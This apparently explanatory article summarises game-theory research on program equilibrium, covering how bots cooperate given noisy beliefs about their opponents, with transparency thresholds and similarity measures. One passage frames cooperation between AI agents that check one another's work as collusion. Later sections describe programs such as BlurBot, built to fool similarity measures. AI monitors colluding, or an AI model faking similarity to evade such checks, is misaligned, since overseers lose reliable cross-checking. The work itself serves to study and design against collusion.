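DupocBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only after proving that its actual opponent cooperates. TauDupocBot loses this protection because its proofs, though still correct, are about the programs that the opponent might be. When its belief is completely vague, each program has a probability of 12.5%, and the three that DupocBot cooperates with have a combined probability of 37.5%. At a caution of 0.2, TauDupocBot therefore cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

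A second gap remains even when the real opponent is one of the programs that TauDupocBot counts as cooperative. The proof shows that this opponent cooperates when it is given the exact identity of the program it faces. In the match, the opponent too has only a belief about which program it faces, and it may defect because that belief is too vague.

### How much information cooperation needs

To compare the two kinds of signal, Duclaux and colleagues measure how much a program learns about its opponent from each. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information. The *transparency level* is the share of those 3 bits that a program would learn, on average, from one name drawn at random from its belief. It ranges from 0, where the program learns nothing, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. The belief in the table comes from a signal with a level of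 about 0.54.

The researchers tried transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with nine levels of caution. For each combination, they computed all the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Every payoff they used is one point lower than the corresponding one here, which does not affect the results.

The table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists:

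| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was always an equilibrium. Below them, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal, populations instead cycled among four programs, and both players cooperated in about 20% of matches.

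With the behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, raising transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 changes the outcome from mutual defection in every equilibrium to full cooperation in every population. The programs' moves explain this change. If both players submit the belief-based version of TitForTatBot at T = 1, each program finds a total of 86.4% in the table and cooperates. If one player switches to TauDupocBot, the other program still cooperates, because it would cooperate with most of the programs that resemble DupocBot. The switch therefore benefits that player only if TauDupocBot defects.

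At T = 1, TauDupocBot's total is 83.8%, so it cooperates. The total falls as the signal becomes vaguer, dropping below the 80% caution level at a transparency of about 0.47. TauDupocBot then defects and gets 4 points instead of 3, so the two TitForTatBots are no longer in equilibrium. A tiny loss of information is enough to cause this because a program's move changes abruptly when its total crosses the caution level.

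At a caution of 1, cooperation needs full transparency partly because of how the researchers construct beliefs. Any temperature above 0 gives every program some probability, so a program that would defect against even one of the eight can never reach a total of 100%.

The syntactic signal needs less transparency than the behavioural signal up to a caution of 0.7, but more at 0.8 and 0.9. At the same transparency level, both remove the same amount of uncertainty, but the pairs of programs they fail to distinguish may differ.

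These thresholds assume that DupocBot defects against DBot and EBot. Whether it does depends on the bounded consistency problem. If it cooperates with them, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency, but at higher levels of caution it is also an equilibrium in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents meant to check one another's work. Cooperation between such agents is collusion, so a designer might want to keep transparency below the threshold.

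### Rivals built to look similar

The players in these experiments could choose only from eight fixed programs and mixtures of them. The researchers took some of the programs in their libraries from a 2013 tournament on the forum LessWrong and others from earlier papers. Nobody wrote a program to fool either distance measure, and doing so is easy. Here is one for the behavioural signal:

```
BlurBot(belief):
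    if belief is certain: return DupocBot's move
    return D
```

The behavioural distance compares the moves that programs make when they know exactly whom they face. BlurBot makes the same moves as DupocBot in that case, so its distance from DupocBot is 0 and opponents receive the same belief about both. But at any transparency below 1, BlurBot defects in every real match. Against the belief-based TitForTatBot in the example above, it would get 4 points.

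Anyone can write such a version of any program in the library. If players may submit these versions, both players can deviate without being detected, as in the theorem discussed earlier, and no equilibrium with less than full transparency includes cooperation.

An even simpler weakness of the syntactic distance is that it ignores limits on proof length. The distance between DupocBot(10) and DupocBot(1,000,000,000) is 0, even though DupocBot(10) always defects. In the experiments, all programs in a match have the same large limit, which avoids this problem. Even with equal limits, changing one branch in a program with hundreds of parts would barely affect the distance.

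ThresholdBots do not have this problem, because a player can change the program's behavior only by changing theta, and any change in theta affects the distance. At the other extreme, Oesterheld and colleagues consider a game in which each player submits a program with a freely chosen tag from 1 to 100, and each program sees only the opponent's tag. A defector can use the same tag as a cooperator, so both players always defect in every equilibrium.

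A similarity measure is harder to fool if it compares the programs on inputs like those in the real match. A comparison that included uncertain beliefs would expose BlurBot. In the neural-network experiment, the tests used the same 50 sets of numbers that determined the payoffs, along with plausible values of the difference signal.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a version of the threshold game in which each player tries to make the other program see a difference of 0. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If a player switches to a program that always defects, the other program still cooperates whenever the attempt succeeds, so the player earns 1 + 3q on average. This is more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation only if q is above two thirds. With these payoffs, cooperation can survive even if players fake similarity successfully more than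 half the time.
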